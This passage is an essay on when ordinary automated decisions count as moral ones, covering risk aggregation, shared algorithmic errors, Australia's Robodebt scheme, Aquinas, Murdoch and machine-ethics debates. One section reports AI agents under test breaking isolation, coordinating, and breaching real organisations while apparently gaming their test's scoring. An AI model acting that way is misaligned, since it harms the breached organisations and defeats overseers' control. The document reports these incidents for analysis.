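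If tiny risks add up, so do tiny delays, and the 2 million hours are a real loss. It is a separate question whether they could outweigh injuries. In a well-known 1998 example, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped in agony in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should interrupt the broadcast to free him, however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss comes close to his. By the same reasoning, saving people a few seconds each would not justify breaking somebody's leg, however many people benefited. But applying this reasoning strictly to traffic would mean slowing every car to walking pace. A more plausible position is that people may accept small risks from one another in return for getting about, provided that everyone benefits and the risks don't always fall on the same people.

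### One rescue or a hundred

The sums so far treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 injuries as equivalent to 100 certain injuries. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether a machine should reason this way. Her answer depends on whether the machine acts for an individual user or for the people who design and regulate it, a question she calls the moral proxy problem.

In Thoma's example, an automated rescue centre can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second choice saves more people on average (1.5 instead of one), but Thoma sees nothing immoral or irrational in choosing the first to be sure of saving somebody.

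Now suppose a designer must settle a hundred such choices in advance, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent. Always choosing the first accident saves exactly 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if fewer than 34 rescues succeed. Thoma puts the chance of that at less than 0.5%. The caution that seemed reasonable in one case would now save about 50 fewer people on average, in order to avoid a very unlikely result.

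Designers therefore have to choose between copying the caution that people reasonably show in single cases and getting the best result over many cases. Thoma does not think the right choice is obvious, and suggests it may vary from one use to another. People's own attitudes don't settle the question. People tend to treat small and large gambles inconsistently, according to the abstract for *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a Global Priorities Institute talk on the same argument. This inconsistency is irrational under the standard theory of rational choice, but the theory doesn't determine which attitude should change.

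For crosswalks, considering all the cases together seems right. Pedestrians have no reason to accept more danger because a particular passenger is in a hurry or likes taking risks. But the argument only works if the cases are independent, as Thoma specifies, and cases handled by copies of the same program often aren't. If all hundred rescues succeeded or failed together because of one hidden flaw, the riskier policy would have a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The designer would then have the same reason for caution as somebody facing a single rescue, but with far more lives at stake.

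Flaws shared by many copies of a system are dangerous. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Separate mistakes even out over a large number of decisions, but a mistake that every copy makes at the same time does not. This is a reason to judge ordinary decisions by their average results but spend more on preventing severe failures than those averages would suggest.

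### Rejected everywhere

A total also leaves out how the harm is distributed. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it affects. If one employer rejects a good applicant for a silly reason, another with different methods may still hire her. The problem arises when many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because they may all make the same mistake and shut her out of a whole line of work.

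Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers make their mistakes independently, about 650 people are wrongly rejected at least once, most of them only once or twice, and almost certainly nobody is rejected by all ten. If all ten employers use the same program, they all reject the same 100 people. The total is still 1,000, but those 100 people cannot find work, which is a severe harm caused by decisions that each looked minor.

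The choice becomes harder if the shared program is more accurate. Say it wrongly rejects only 5% of qualified people. The number of wrongful rejections falls by half, to 500, but 50 people are now rejected everywhere they apply. Someone who only counts mistakes would prefer the shared program, but someone worried about the worst-off applicants might prefer ten less accurate programs that disagree with one another. Checks for bias between groups may miss the problem, because a program can reject men and women, or Black and white applicants, at equal rates and still wrongly reject the same individuals every time.

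The same thing could happen on the road. If a car's software recognised a wheelchair user poorly, that person would face the same flaw at every crosswalk, from every car that ran the software. An average risk of 1 in 100 million per pass would then be misleading, because most pedestrians would face almost no extra risk and a few would face a great deal.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the harm such decisions can do when the rule behind them is wrong. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services used an automated system to look for people who had been overpaid social security. Its central step was a division, with no machine learning or difficult prediction involved.

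Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers covered a whole year or a period of employment. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* collects passages from the official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), that describe how the system used these figures. The system compared them with the income a person had declared and, if the two differed, told her to go online and explain. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or accepted the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights. It treated the result as her real income and raised a debt for any fortnight in which that income would have reduced her benefit.

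In an invented example, a student earns $1,000 a fortnight in a café from July to December, $13,000 altogether. She then loses the job and claims a benefit for the 13 fortnights from January to June, declaring everything correctly. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight. The café's return gives the whole tax year as her period of work, so averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The system calculates an overpayment of $175 for each of the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of $2,275, which a 10% penalty takes past $2,500, although she owes nothing. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

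Before Robodebt, the department used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result was accurate. Staff examined each file and could ask employers for information. They reviewed about 20,000 files for each year. Robodebt applied averaging automatically whenever a person did not supply a better answer, went back about five years, and aimed to remove staff from the process as far as possible. Its first stage covered 866,857 possible overpayments. The government expected a package of measures to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

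*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving the latest settlement, puts the unlawful debts at no less than $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by cutting their benefits and taking their tax refunds. The average claim was about $4,000, a lot of money for someone on benefits. Some people who had received these debts died by suicide. The decisions were frequent and at first hard to see, but they were small only compared with a government budget.

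For the first year and a half, the scheme's faults were largely hidden from the public. Each debt looked like a private disagreement between one person and a government office. To contest a debt, a person might need payslips from five years earlier, which nobody had told them to keep. The faults were easier to see inside the government. In 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging might not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and claimed that how payments were calculated would not change. The Commission concluded that a pilot had indicated that debts would probably be inaccurate in 60% of the planned cases. Managers nevertheless judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and it did very well on those measures.

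Some people appealed to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. The Commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings and that officials have a system for alerting their seniors to important ones. Without these measures, someone could win her own case while the system kept sending the same kind of debt to other people.

By early 2017, journalists, welfare groups and the department's own staff were all criticising the scheme. One employee reported that colleagues were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. But the two departments deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating, and the scheme ran for almost three more years. This weakens the idea that ordinary decisions do harm mainly because nobody sees them, since people saw these decisions and the officials who could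 have stopped them had reasons not to.

The Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its 57 recommendations included a clear way to challenge automated decisions, plain explanations of how they work, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems for fairness.

Compensating people has taken much longer than raising the debts did. The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day set for the trial, and a court approved payments of about $112 million the following June. The Commission then brought to light thousands of documents, which led to a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. That claim settled before trial, and in June 2026 Beach approved this second settlement of up to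 $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. People who had repaid unlawful debts can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving further loss. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

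This case supports both sides, because it consisted of routine decisions by ordinary software and was also one of the worst failures in the history of Australian government. It does not clearly show that the software needed moral reasoning. A program that considered each person's hardship before sending a notice might have spared some of the most vulnerable people, but it would still have used the wrong income for the student in the café. The important mistake was in a rule that people had chosen, and who should answer for such rules is a separate question.

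### Tests that reached real organisations

The people who worry most about severe failures gained some evidence in 2026, when AI agents got into real organisations' systems while companies were testing them. Agents are programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that its staff had set up wrongly.

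These incidents did far less harm than the invented disaster that injures 100,000 people, but they are evidence about how likely such a disaster is. Engineers often study rare accidents by counting near misses and estimating what share would have turned out badly. Several breaches within a few months, at companies that knew they were testing dangerous abilities, make it hard to believe that loss of control is a one-in-a-million event. But nobody knows what share of such breaches would become disasters. The record also goes out of date quickly. Last year's crosswalk injuries are a fair guide to next year's if the software stays the same, but last year's breaches may be a poor guide to the next model, which may be able to do things the last one could not.

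Ordinary performance would not have given much warning either. An agent can complete millions of harmless tasks and still break into a company when a test gives it the opportunity, and its average performance would hardly change. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that getting everyday decisions right will also prevent severe failures.

The incidents had ordinary elements too. METR's investigators thought that the agents in the July attack had mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them. Trying to do well on a given measure is common in everyday automated work, and Robodebt's managers did it too. The breaches that Anthropic reported began with ordinary mistakes in setting up a test.

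### Sudden and gradual disasters

The most severe failures are existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or another catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes two ways AI might cause one. A decisive risk involves a sudden, overwhelming event, such as an AI far more capable than people seizing control. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be a decisive moment. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, which researchers usually classify as ethical or social, until together they pass a critical threshold. For example, political and economic institutions might weaken gradually until a shock they could once have survived destroys them.

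The argument from scale can mislead when harm appears only past a threshold, because it assumes that every extra decision adds the same small amount of risk. Suppose that every clinic in a city uses a booking program to fill cancelled appointments. Each booking helps a patient but removes a little spare capacity. If the clinics go from 90% full to 99% full, nothing bad happens in a normal year, but in a severe flu season thousands of people can't see a doctor. Checking the bookings one by one would reveal nothing wrong, and multiplying the average harm per booking by the number of bookings would have given zero every year until that flu season.

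Severe failures sometimes grow out of small steps. In her 1996 study of the *Challenger* space shuttle, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA's staff kept finding damage to the booster rockets' seals after successful flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. In January 1986 the seals failed on a cold morning and seven astronauts died. Robodebt was similar in that officials could treat each tribunal ruling as a single lost case and carry on.

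This kind of evidence is easy to overrate. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find small decisions that preceded it, but the same decisions may also have preceded thousands of uneventful days that nobody investigated. To learn how often small failures lead to large ones, researchers would have to track small failures as they occur, including the many that lead to nothing worse. Companies could do this more easily for automated systems than for people, because software can log every decision it makes.

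If most severe AI failures are gradual, work on ordinary decisions will also help prevent disasters, and the two sides will compete for researchers less than they suppose. For example, counting how often tribunals overturned Robodebt's decisions could have given warning long before 2019. But if Ord is right about the worst cases, there may be no series of smaller harms to count. Safeguards would then have to work the first time, and a good record at crosswalks or in clinics would give little reason to expect them to.

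## When does anyone's choice count as a moral choice?

We cannot tell from the size of a harm whether anyone made a moral choice in causing it. People can do great harm by accident and can face a moral choice when little is at stake. Philosophers and theologians have argued for centuries about which human choices count as moral, and some of their examples are as small as picking up a straw.

### Straws and beards

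In his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas separates kinds of act from individual acts (*Question 18. The good and evil of human acts, in general*, New Advent translation). Giving alms to someone in need is a good kind of act, and stealing is a bad kind. He calls picking up a straw or walking in the fields indifferent kinds of act, because nothing in their description agrees with reason or goes against it.

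Unlike walking in general, a particular walk has a purpose. Aquinas argues that anyone who acts after deliberation has an end in view, and that reason either would or would not approve of that end. He concludes that every deliberate individual act is good or bad. Someone who walks in the fields to rest after work does well, but she does badly if she takes the same walk to avoid a sick neighbour who is expecting her, even though an onlooker would see no difference.

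When a man strokes his beard without thinking, his reason is not directing his hand. Aquinas concludes that the movement is not, properly speaking, a moral act. A moral act in this sense is one that we can judge good or bad, so a deliberate theft is a moral act even though it is wrong.

An act can count as a moral choice even if it affects nobody else. Aristotle said that a spendthrift who hurts only himself is not really evil. Aquinas answers that Aristotle was using "evil" for people who hurt others, whereas he himself uses it for anything contrary to right reason. He even accepts that an idle word is a fault if it serves no need or useful purpose, though he allows that resting the body can be a good end.

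John Duns Scotus held that a deliberate individual act can be indifferent too. The 1907 *Catholic Encyclopedia*, reproduced by New Advent, describes how his followers and those of Aquinas understood the disagreement. For the Scotists, an act is morally good only if the person directs it to a positively good end. If a man eats his lunch with no such end in mind, he has done nothing good and nothing wrong, so his eating is indifferent. For the followers of Aquinas, his eating is good as long as his purpose is not a bad one and he eats in a reasonable way.

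The two schools therefore agree that the lunch is not wrong, but differ about what makes an act "good". A stricter group of theologians combined the Scotists' high standard for goodness with Aquinas's claim that no deliberate act is indifferent, which makes the lunch a sin. The encyclopedia rejects this as stricter than even very conscientious people are in practice. A later encyclopedia article, *Indifferent Acts*, says that Catholic theologians now commonly accept Aquinas's view. Scotus seems closer to how most people talk today, since hardly anyone would call an ordinary lunch morally good.

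The 1907 article also mentions an exception that may matter more than the disagreement itself. It reports general agreement that an act is indifferent when a person deliberates about it without any thought of right and wrong, as people usually do when they read or write. Aquinas's text makes no such exception. If we accept it, most everyday decisions don't count as moral choices, because most everyday deliberation is about how to get something done. But the exception also has the awkward result that a landlord who thinks hard about his rents and never about his tenants would make fewer moral choices than one who worries about them.

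### When the best is required

Maximising consequentialism is the view that an act is right only if no available alternative would have better consequences overall. This view makes almost every choice a moral one, because people could nearly always spend their time and money in some other way. Suppose a woman with a free evening can either watch a film, which would give her 10 units of well-being, or answer calls at a helpline, which would give the callers 20 units and her none. The theory implies that watching the film would be wrong. More than one option can be right only when the best options tie, as they would if the helpline didn't need her and she were choosing between two equally good films.

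How often options tie depends on which consequences count. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman pointed out that trivial acts can affect which children people conceive, and so who is alive centuries later. If the woman takes an extra minute to choose a shirt, she may hold up a stranger on the stairs, who gets home later and conceives a different child. Two shirts will therefore hardly ever tie in their actual results, though nobody could know which was better. If the only results that count are those she can reasonably expect, the shirts do tie, and the theory permits either one. Choosing the film would still be wrong, because she can foresee that the callers would gain more.

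Consequentialists can hold that nearly every choice is morally significant and still think people should make few choices by moral reasoning. Someone who stopped to calculate at every step would probably do less good than someone with decent habits. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* that "ninety-nine hundredths of all our actions" have motives other than duty, and rightly so, unless duty forbids the action.

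Many philosophers think even this counts too many choices as moral. Immanuel Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), mocked the "fantastically virtuous" man who thinks it matters morally whether he has meat or fish, or beer or wine, when both agree with him. Kant wrote that such a man "strews all his steps with duties, as with mantraps".

Susan Wolf's 1982 essay "Moral Saints" defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. A saint who is always feeding the hungry or raising money has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. Nobody needs any particular one of these to live well, but a life with nothing like them would be strangely barren. Wolf thinks that we can also judge a life from a nonmoral point of view, and that being morally better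 is not always better. She does not conclude that we need a more relaxed morality.

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (also 1982), makes the limit part of morality itself by proposing that people may give their own interests extra weight, within reason. If the woman may count her own well-being three times over, the film counts for 30 against the callers' 20, and she may watch it. If the callers would gain 50, she should go to the helpline. Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that the extra weight seems to permit too much. If people may refuse to give up $10,000 to save a stranger's life, it is unclear why they may not also kill a stranger to gain $10,000. The obvious answer is to add a separate rule against harming people, but that rule needs its own defence.

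Even with Scheffler's permission, the woman's choice about her evening is still a moral one. To find out whether she could watch the film, we had to compare her enjoyment with the callers' need, and "she may" is a moral verdict just as "she must" is. Scheffler and the consequentialists can therefore agree about how many choices morality covers while disagreeing about how much it demands. Kant goes further in the case of the beer and the wine, because he thinks it is a mistake even to treat that choice as a question of duty.

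### The mother-in-law's second look

All these arguments start from something a person chooses to do. The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch thought this starting point left out most of moral life. Her 1964 essay, republished by The Yale Review as *The Idea of Perfection*, is one of three she collected in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). Philosophers who write about her rely mainly on that book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*.

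Murdoch attacked a picture of morality that she found in Stuart Hampshire and other philosophers of her time. She compared it to a visit to a shop, where a customer looks over the goods objectively and then chooses. In this picture, only the choice matters morally, and what happens in the customer's mind counts, if at all, as preparation for it.

Against this, Murdoch describes a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, unpolished, brusque and tiresomely juvenile, but M is a very correct person and always behaves beautifully towards D. M tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and she decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as refreshingly simple, spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch suggests imagining that D has emigrated or died, so that nothing in D's behaviour can explain why M's view changed.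 M's own behaviour stays as good as it was.

If M has done something worthwhile, as Murdoch expects us to think, then some moral activity is inward. A defender of Hampshire's picture could reply that M's change of mind only means she would now say different things about D if asked. Murdoch answers that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind, whereas in the story M has been working to change her view of D.

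Murdoch calls this work "attention", a term she takes from Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze directed at an individual. Attention affects choice because people can choose only among the possibilities they see. A mother-in-law who sees her daughter-in-law as vulgar faces different choices from one who sees her as shy and cheerful. By the time a crucial decision arrives, Murdoch writes, "most of the business of choosing is already over". So moral life goes on all the time, including between explicit choices. *The exploration of moral life*, by the philosopher Carla Bagnoli, connects this with Murdoch's central question of whether and how people can become better.

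She did not think every errand was a moral struggle. When we pay our bills, she says, we are often just "anybody" doing what is proper for ordinary public reasons. She then partly takes this back by saying that people keep making small efforts to see things clearly even when nothing much seems to be happening. Both remarks can be true, since a customer may need no moral thought to pay for a meal but still need a good deal of it in how they look at the waiter.

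Murdoch acknowledges that M may be deceiving herself because she can't bear to think that her son has made a mistake. An observer couldn't tell this apart from an honest change of mind, and M might not be able to either. Moral activity is much more common on Murdoch's view than on Hampshire's, but it is also much harder to identify.

### Does the word still distinguish anything?

If moral life never stops, it is hard to see what the word "moral" adds. In *Iris Murdoch*, the philosopher Anil Gomes asks whether Murdoch's "moral vision" is vision of moral things or a moral kind of vision. He thinks either description can mislead, because for Murdoch there is no distinctively moral vision, only vision. In Murdoch's example, M simply sees her daughter-in-law better than before.

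Mary Midgley's *Is moral a dirty word* (1972) takes up a suggestion of Philippa Foot's and proposes a narrower use of "moral", in which the word's central function is to mark a certain seriousness and importance. Midgley's example is someone who says that we can't just do what we fancy, because there is a moral question involved. Saying this would be pointless if everything involved a moral question.

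A follower of Murdoch could fairly reply that every physical object has some mass, yet people still find it useful to call a few of them heavy. Similarly, every choice could have a moral side, and we could keep the phrase "a moral choice" for those in which that side is large. The phrase would still be useful, but we would be asking how much morality matters in each choice instead of sorting choices into moral ones and others. For small choices, that is probably a better question.

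Importance can't be the whole test, though. A young pianist choosing between two conservatoires faces one of the most important decisions of her life, but it may raise no moral question. If she has promised to ring a friend that evening and doesn't feel like it, whether to ring anyway is a moral question, but one of almost no importance. Midgley recognised that seriousness needed a fuller explanation.

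### Five signals a day

Psychologists have studied this question by asking people about their daily lives. For *Morality in everyday life* (2014), Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and prompted them by smartphone five times a day for three days, at random moments between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each time, participants reported whether they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, or chose "none of the above". If they reported an act, they described it in their own words.

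The participants sent 13,240 reports, and 28.9% of these mentioned a moral or immoral event. Good events appeared in 15.3% of reports and bad events in 13.6%. About half of the events concerned care or harm, roughly one in seven concerned fairness, and roughly one in eight concerned honesty. Earlier events also seemed to influence later ones. People who had benefited from a good deed were more likely than average to do one later that day, but people who had already done a good deed were more likely than average to do something bad.

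The 28.9% is a share of hours, not the share of people's choices that are moral, and any of those hours could have contained dozens of choices. It also includes acts that participants only saw or heard about, and they often learned of immoral acts in particular through gossip or news. They therefore reported acts of their own in a smaller share of hours.

The answers also depend on what participants were willing to admit. They were more likely to report having done something moral than something immoral, which may be accurate or may be self-flattery. Bollich et al. (2015) warn that self-reports are an inadequate substitute for measuring moral behaviour directly, but add that laboratory experiments may not reflect everyday behaviour either.

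A deeper limit is that participants decided for themselves what counted as moral. Linda Skitka, one of the researchers, presents this as an advantage in UIC Today's *Morality not tied to religious beliefs, study finds*, because it shows how people describe their own moral experience instead of how they react to artificial examples. It does show that, but it can't show whether people overlook moral choices, because they can't report what they haven't noticed. The landlord who never thinks about his tenants would have answered "none of the above". M probably would have too, because the question was about acts and she had only changed her mind. The study is good evidence that ordinary people find moral events in ordinary days, but it doesn't help us decide between the views of Aquinas, Scotus and Murdoch.

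### Whom to serve first

These arguments suggest four tests for a moral choice: whether it affects other people, whether the person deliberates, whether values conflict, and whether they have to answer for it. A small case shows how the tests differ. A man reaches a clinic's front desk to change an appointment. A second or two later, a woman arrives who is leaning on the counter and seems to be in pain. Whoever goes second will wait about three minutes.

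The receptionist's choice affects other people, since one of them has to wait, and three minutes may feel long to the woman. But this test is so easy to pass that the receptionist's choice of where to park that morning would also count, if somebody else wanted the space. Requiring a larger effect would exclude the parking choice, but might also exclude the choice of who waits three minutes. The test also leaves out M, whose change of mind affected nobody, and the spendthrift who hurts only himself.

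Whether the receptionist deliberates depends on how busy she is. If she stops to think about who should go first, Aquinas would call her choice a moral act. If she automatically says "Next, please" to the nearer person, she is more like the man stroking his beard. That comparison may be fair on a hectic morning. It seems wrong if, over twenty years in the job, she has got into the habit of serving well-dressed people first, because the habit means she no longer needs to deliberate and makes the unfairness worse. A defender of the test could say that she is responsible for letting the habit form. The moral choice would then have happened years ago, or in many small steps since, which is close to what Murdoch thought.

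Taking people in order conflicts here with helping the one in greater need. Without the woman's pain there would be no conflict, and the receptionist would simply serve the man. If the woman were well and the receptionist served her first because they were friends, no serious values would conflict, because the receptionist would know that the man was first and that friendship is no reason to make him wait. She would still have made a moral choice, and a slightly bad one. Conflict is therefore a better sign that a choice is difficult than that it is moral. A receptionist also won't feel any conflict if she doesn't notice the woman's pain.

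Answerability fits this case best. The man can ask why he had to wait, and the woman's pain is a good answer. Mill connected moral wrong with answerability in *Utilitarianism*, where he wrote that calling an act wrong implies that the person deserves some punishment for it, if only from her own conscience. The test needs a limit, because people also have to answer for choices that have nothing to do with morality. The clinic's manager, for example, can ask the receptionist why she filed a form under the wrong letter. The man's question is a moral one because he had a claim to fair treatment and the receptionist might have ignored it.

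Answerability, unlike the test of deliberation, also covers the automatic "Next, please". If the receptionist serves the man first and the woman complains, the receptionist can't defend herself by saying that she never thought about it. She can say she didn't see the woman was in pain, but whether that excuses her depends on whether she should have looked.

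## Does the possibility of harm make a machine's ordinary decision a moral one?

Nearly every human choice affects somebody, so an effect on others is a poor test of whether a choice is a moral one. Some researchers apply a similar test to machines, treating any decision that might do harm as a moral one. Their critics object that a kettle might do harm too, yet people don't want it to reason about ethics.

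### Lunch in a care home

The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz wrote in 2016 that any everyday decision a machine makes can turn into a morally charged one, in which every option, including doing nothing, might hurt someone. For example, a robot that delivers lunch in a care home may for weeks decide nothing more important than which corridor to take. Then one day it finds a resident on the floor while carrying a meal to a diabetic who has had her insulin and needs to eat soon. It can stay with the resident on the floor or deliver the meal, and its makers probably never planned for this choice. Scheutz concluded that the only way to minimise harm to people is to build robots that recognise and resolve such situations much as people do.

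In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) called for this ability in every cognitive system meant for human social settings. He wrote that no existing cognitive architecture (the design that connects a robot's perception, reasoning and action) had even a rudimentary form of it.

Floridi and Sanders take an even broader view of good and evil in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*. They hold that an action can be evil even when no living, feeling creature takes part, so a program could suffer evil as well as do it. In 2004 they called an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and counted anything that can perform such actions as a moral agent. They require an agent to interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside prompt, and adapt the rules by which it changes, but not to have free will, feelings or thoughts.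 Floridi's later chapter, *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, separates how artificial agents behave from whether they are responsible, so a machine can behave well or badly without being responsible for anything.

Floridi and Sanders also suggested that an agent is good if all its actions stay within a threshold, and evil if any of them doesn't. By this test, a booking program that must book urgent referrals within two weeks would become evil the first time it booked one for the fifteenth day, though most people would just call that a fault.

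Scheutz wants machines to reason about morality, whereas Floridi and Sanders only describe what machines do. Under their definition, a booking program that learns from past attendance could be a moral agent even though it has no way of weighing right and wrong.

### Kettles, fridges and factory robots

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticize Scheutz's argument, first asking how autonomous a machine must be for it to apply and what counts as harm. Industrial robots vary in autonomy, and some have seriously injured or killed people working beside them. Scheutz's argument would seem to require moral reasoning in those robots too.

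Harm need not be physical, either. An internet-connected household device can give hackers or unrelated companies access to personal information. Misuse of that information can prevent somebody from getting a mortgage, or expose them to stalking and blackmail. If this kind of harm counts, and any machine that might do harm needs moral reasoning, then televisions, phones, fridges, alarm clocks and kettles all need it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call this conclusion untenable and reject the argument that leads to it.

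Ben Byford, a contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, agrees that indirect harms should count but finds the conclusion less absurd. He points out that household devices usually connect through a hub, and that one moral reasoner in the hub could supervise all of them. A kettle would then not need its own moral reasoner, but this doesn't explain why a kettle needs supervising.

Scheutz could give a better answer, which is that he describes a dilemma in which every option might hurt someone, and that his 2017 proposal concerns cognitive systems. The critics' paraphrase is looser and covers any situation in which a robot's action or inaction could harm somebody. An ordinary kettle has no options to weigh, so it never faces a dilemma. A factory robot might face one if, for example, it had to either drop a heavy part or swing it past a worker. But the usual solution is to put a fence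 around the robot, which supports the critics.

### What the kettle refutes

The kettle objection shows that a machine can risk causing harm without needing moral reasoning, but not that its decisions are morally neutral. The objection relies on our thinking that some of their effects are bad, because we wouldn't mind a fridge passing on its owner's habits if nothing bad could come of it. The longer waits that Samorani and colleagues found for Black patients are unfair whether or not the scheduling program could ever reason about fairness.

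Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that robots can and should work where the moral stakes are high. They object only to giving robots ethical reasoning. Their objection therefore doesn't affect the definition of a morally qualifiable action, which doesn't require reasoning. An ordinary kettle is not an agent under that definition, because it can't adapt its own rules.

A weakness of the broad view is that if a bare possibility of harm is enough, almost everything a machine does is morally significant, and we learn very little by calling a decision significant. It seems sensible to count only foreseeable effects, as with human choices. For a machine, these are the effects its designers could reasonably expect.

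### Dogs, microwaves and emergency calls

The most useful idea in the attack is the distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A moral role is a task in which others rely on whoever performs it to make the moral judgement. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a therapy dog in a home for elderly people. The dog could hurt a frail resident, so its handlers train it to be safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics or asks whether it is a "moral dog".

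They then present machine ethicists with a dilemma. If machines in hospitals and armies will have no moral role, there is little new to discuss, because hospitals have used such machines for years, including microwaves and coffee machines. If machine ethicists say that machines will inevitably take on moral roles, they have to explain why, since many useful machines have not. Corti, for example, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision and the responsibility to the human operator. Even the Andersons, who build machines that weigh duties, would keep people in charge where the ethics is in dispute.

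Corti's output still matters morally. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 callers are having a heart attack. A sensitive setting flags nine of them and 90 other callers, while a stricter one flags seven of them and 20 others. The stricter setting raises 70 fewer false alarms but misses two more heart attacks. Somebody at the company or the emergency service has to choose between the settings, and that choice affects every call, although Corti itself has no moral role. The operator can overrule the program when it flags a call, but may not think to look for a heart attack when it doesn't.

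Adam Poulsen asks whether a therapy dog wouldn't be better company if it understood the residents' values. It surely would, but this shows only that moral understanding can be an advantage, and the critics were asking whether a machine in a hospital needs it.

### Is "moral" only a grander word for "safe"?

Machine ethicists sometimes defend artificial moral agents as a way to stop robots hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines without making them moral agents. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. They argue that if "moral" only means that a machine avoids hurting people, "safe" is the accurate word. They think "moral" also misleads the public, because it may lead people to believe that a robot cares about them. They therefore want a moratorium on selling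 robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

The roboticist Alan Winfield considers the moratorium premature. In 2019 he knew of only a handful of explicitly ethical machines, all laboratory prototypes. But he thinks that protecting someone can be a moral act as well as a safe one. If you stop a child who is looking at her phone from walking into a hole in the pavement, you keep her safe, and your action is also good because you cared about her. Winfield accepts that robots have no intentions, but says that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This argument seems to apply too broadly. The engineer who put a guard on a lawn mower presumably wanted to protect people's feet, so the mower would embody good intentions too.

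The philosopher Fabio Fossa offers a better example. He imagines a robot that feeds a patient whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgement. She decides to stop eating and let herself die. The robot keeps feeding her safely, without hurting her physically, but most people would still think that it wrongs her. A machine's behaviour can therefore be safe and still be morally wrong, as the critics accept when they say that ethics is more than safety.

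The case of Fossa's patient still doesn't show that the robot must reason about morality. Its makers could have given it a rule to stop whenever a patient refuses food. That rule would work for her, but it might be bad for a confused patient who refuses lunch because he thinks he has already eaten. Telling these patients apart takes judgement, which a nurse could provide.

### When a machine takes over a person's task

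Poulsen and colleagues each answer the critics separately because they disagree about how much moral reasoning machines need. Fossa, one of them, thinks it depends on the task. If a person needs moral agency to do a job, a machine that does the whole job without supervision takes over a moral role, even if nobody intended it to. Corti does only part of an emergency operator's job. If the emergency service automated all of it, Fossa says, the system would have to make decisions that human operators would find morally satisfactory.

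Fossa applies this to cars, because driving arguably requires moral agency. We could ban self-driving cars, build them without moral sensitivity, or try to make them morally sensitive. He prefers the last option. He also considers machines that stop whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation, but thinks they would lose much of their appeal, since people want autonomous machines to work without help.

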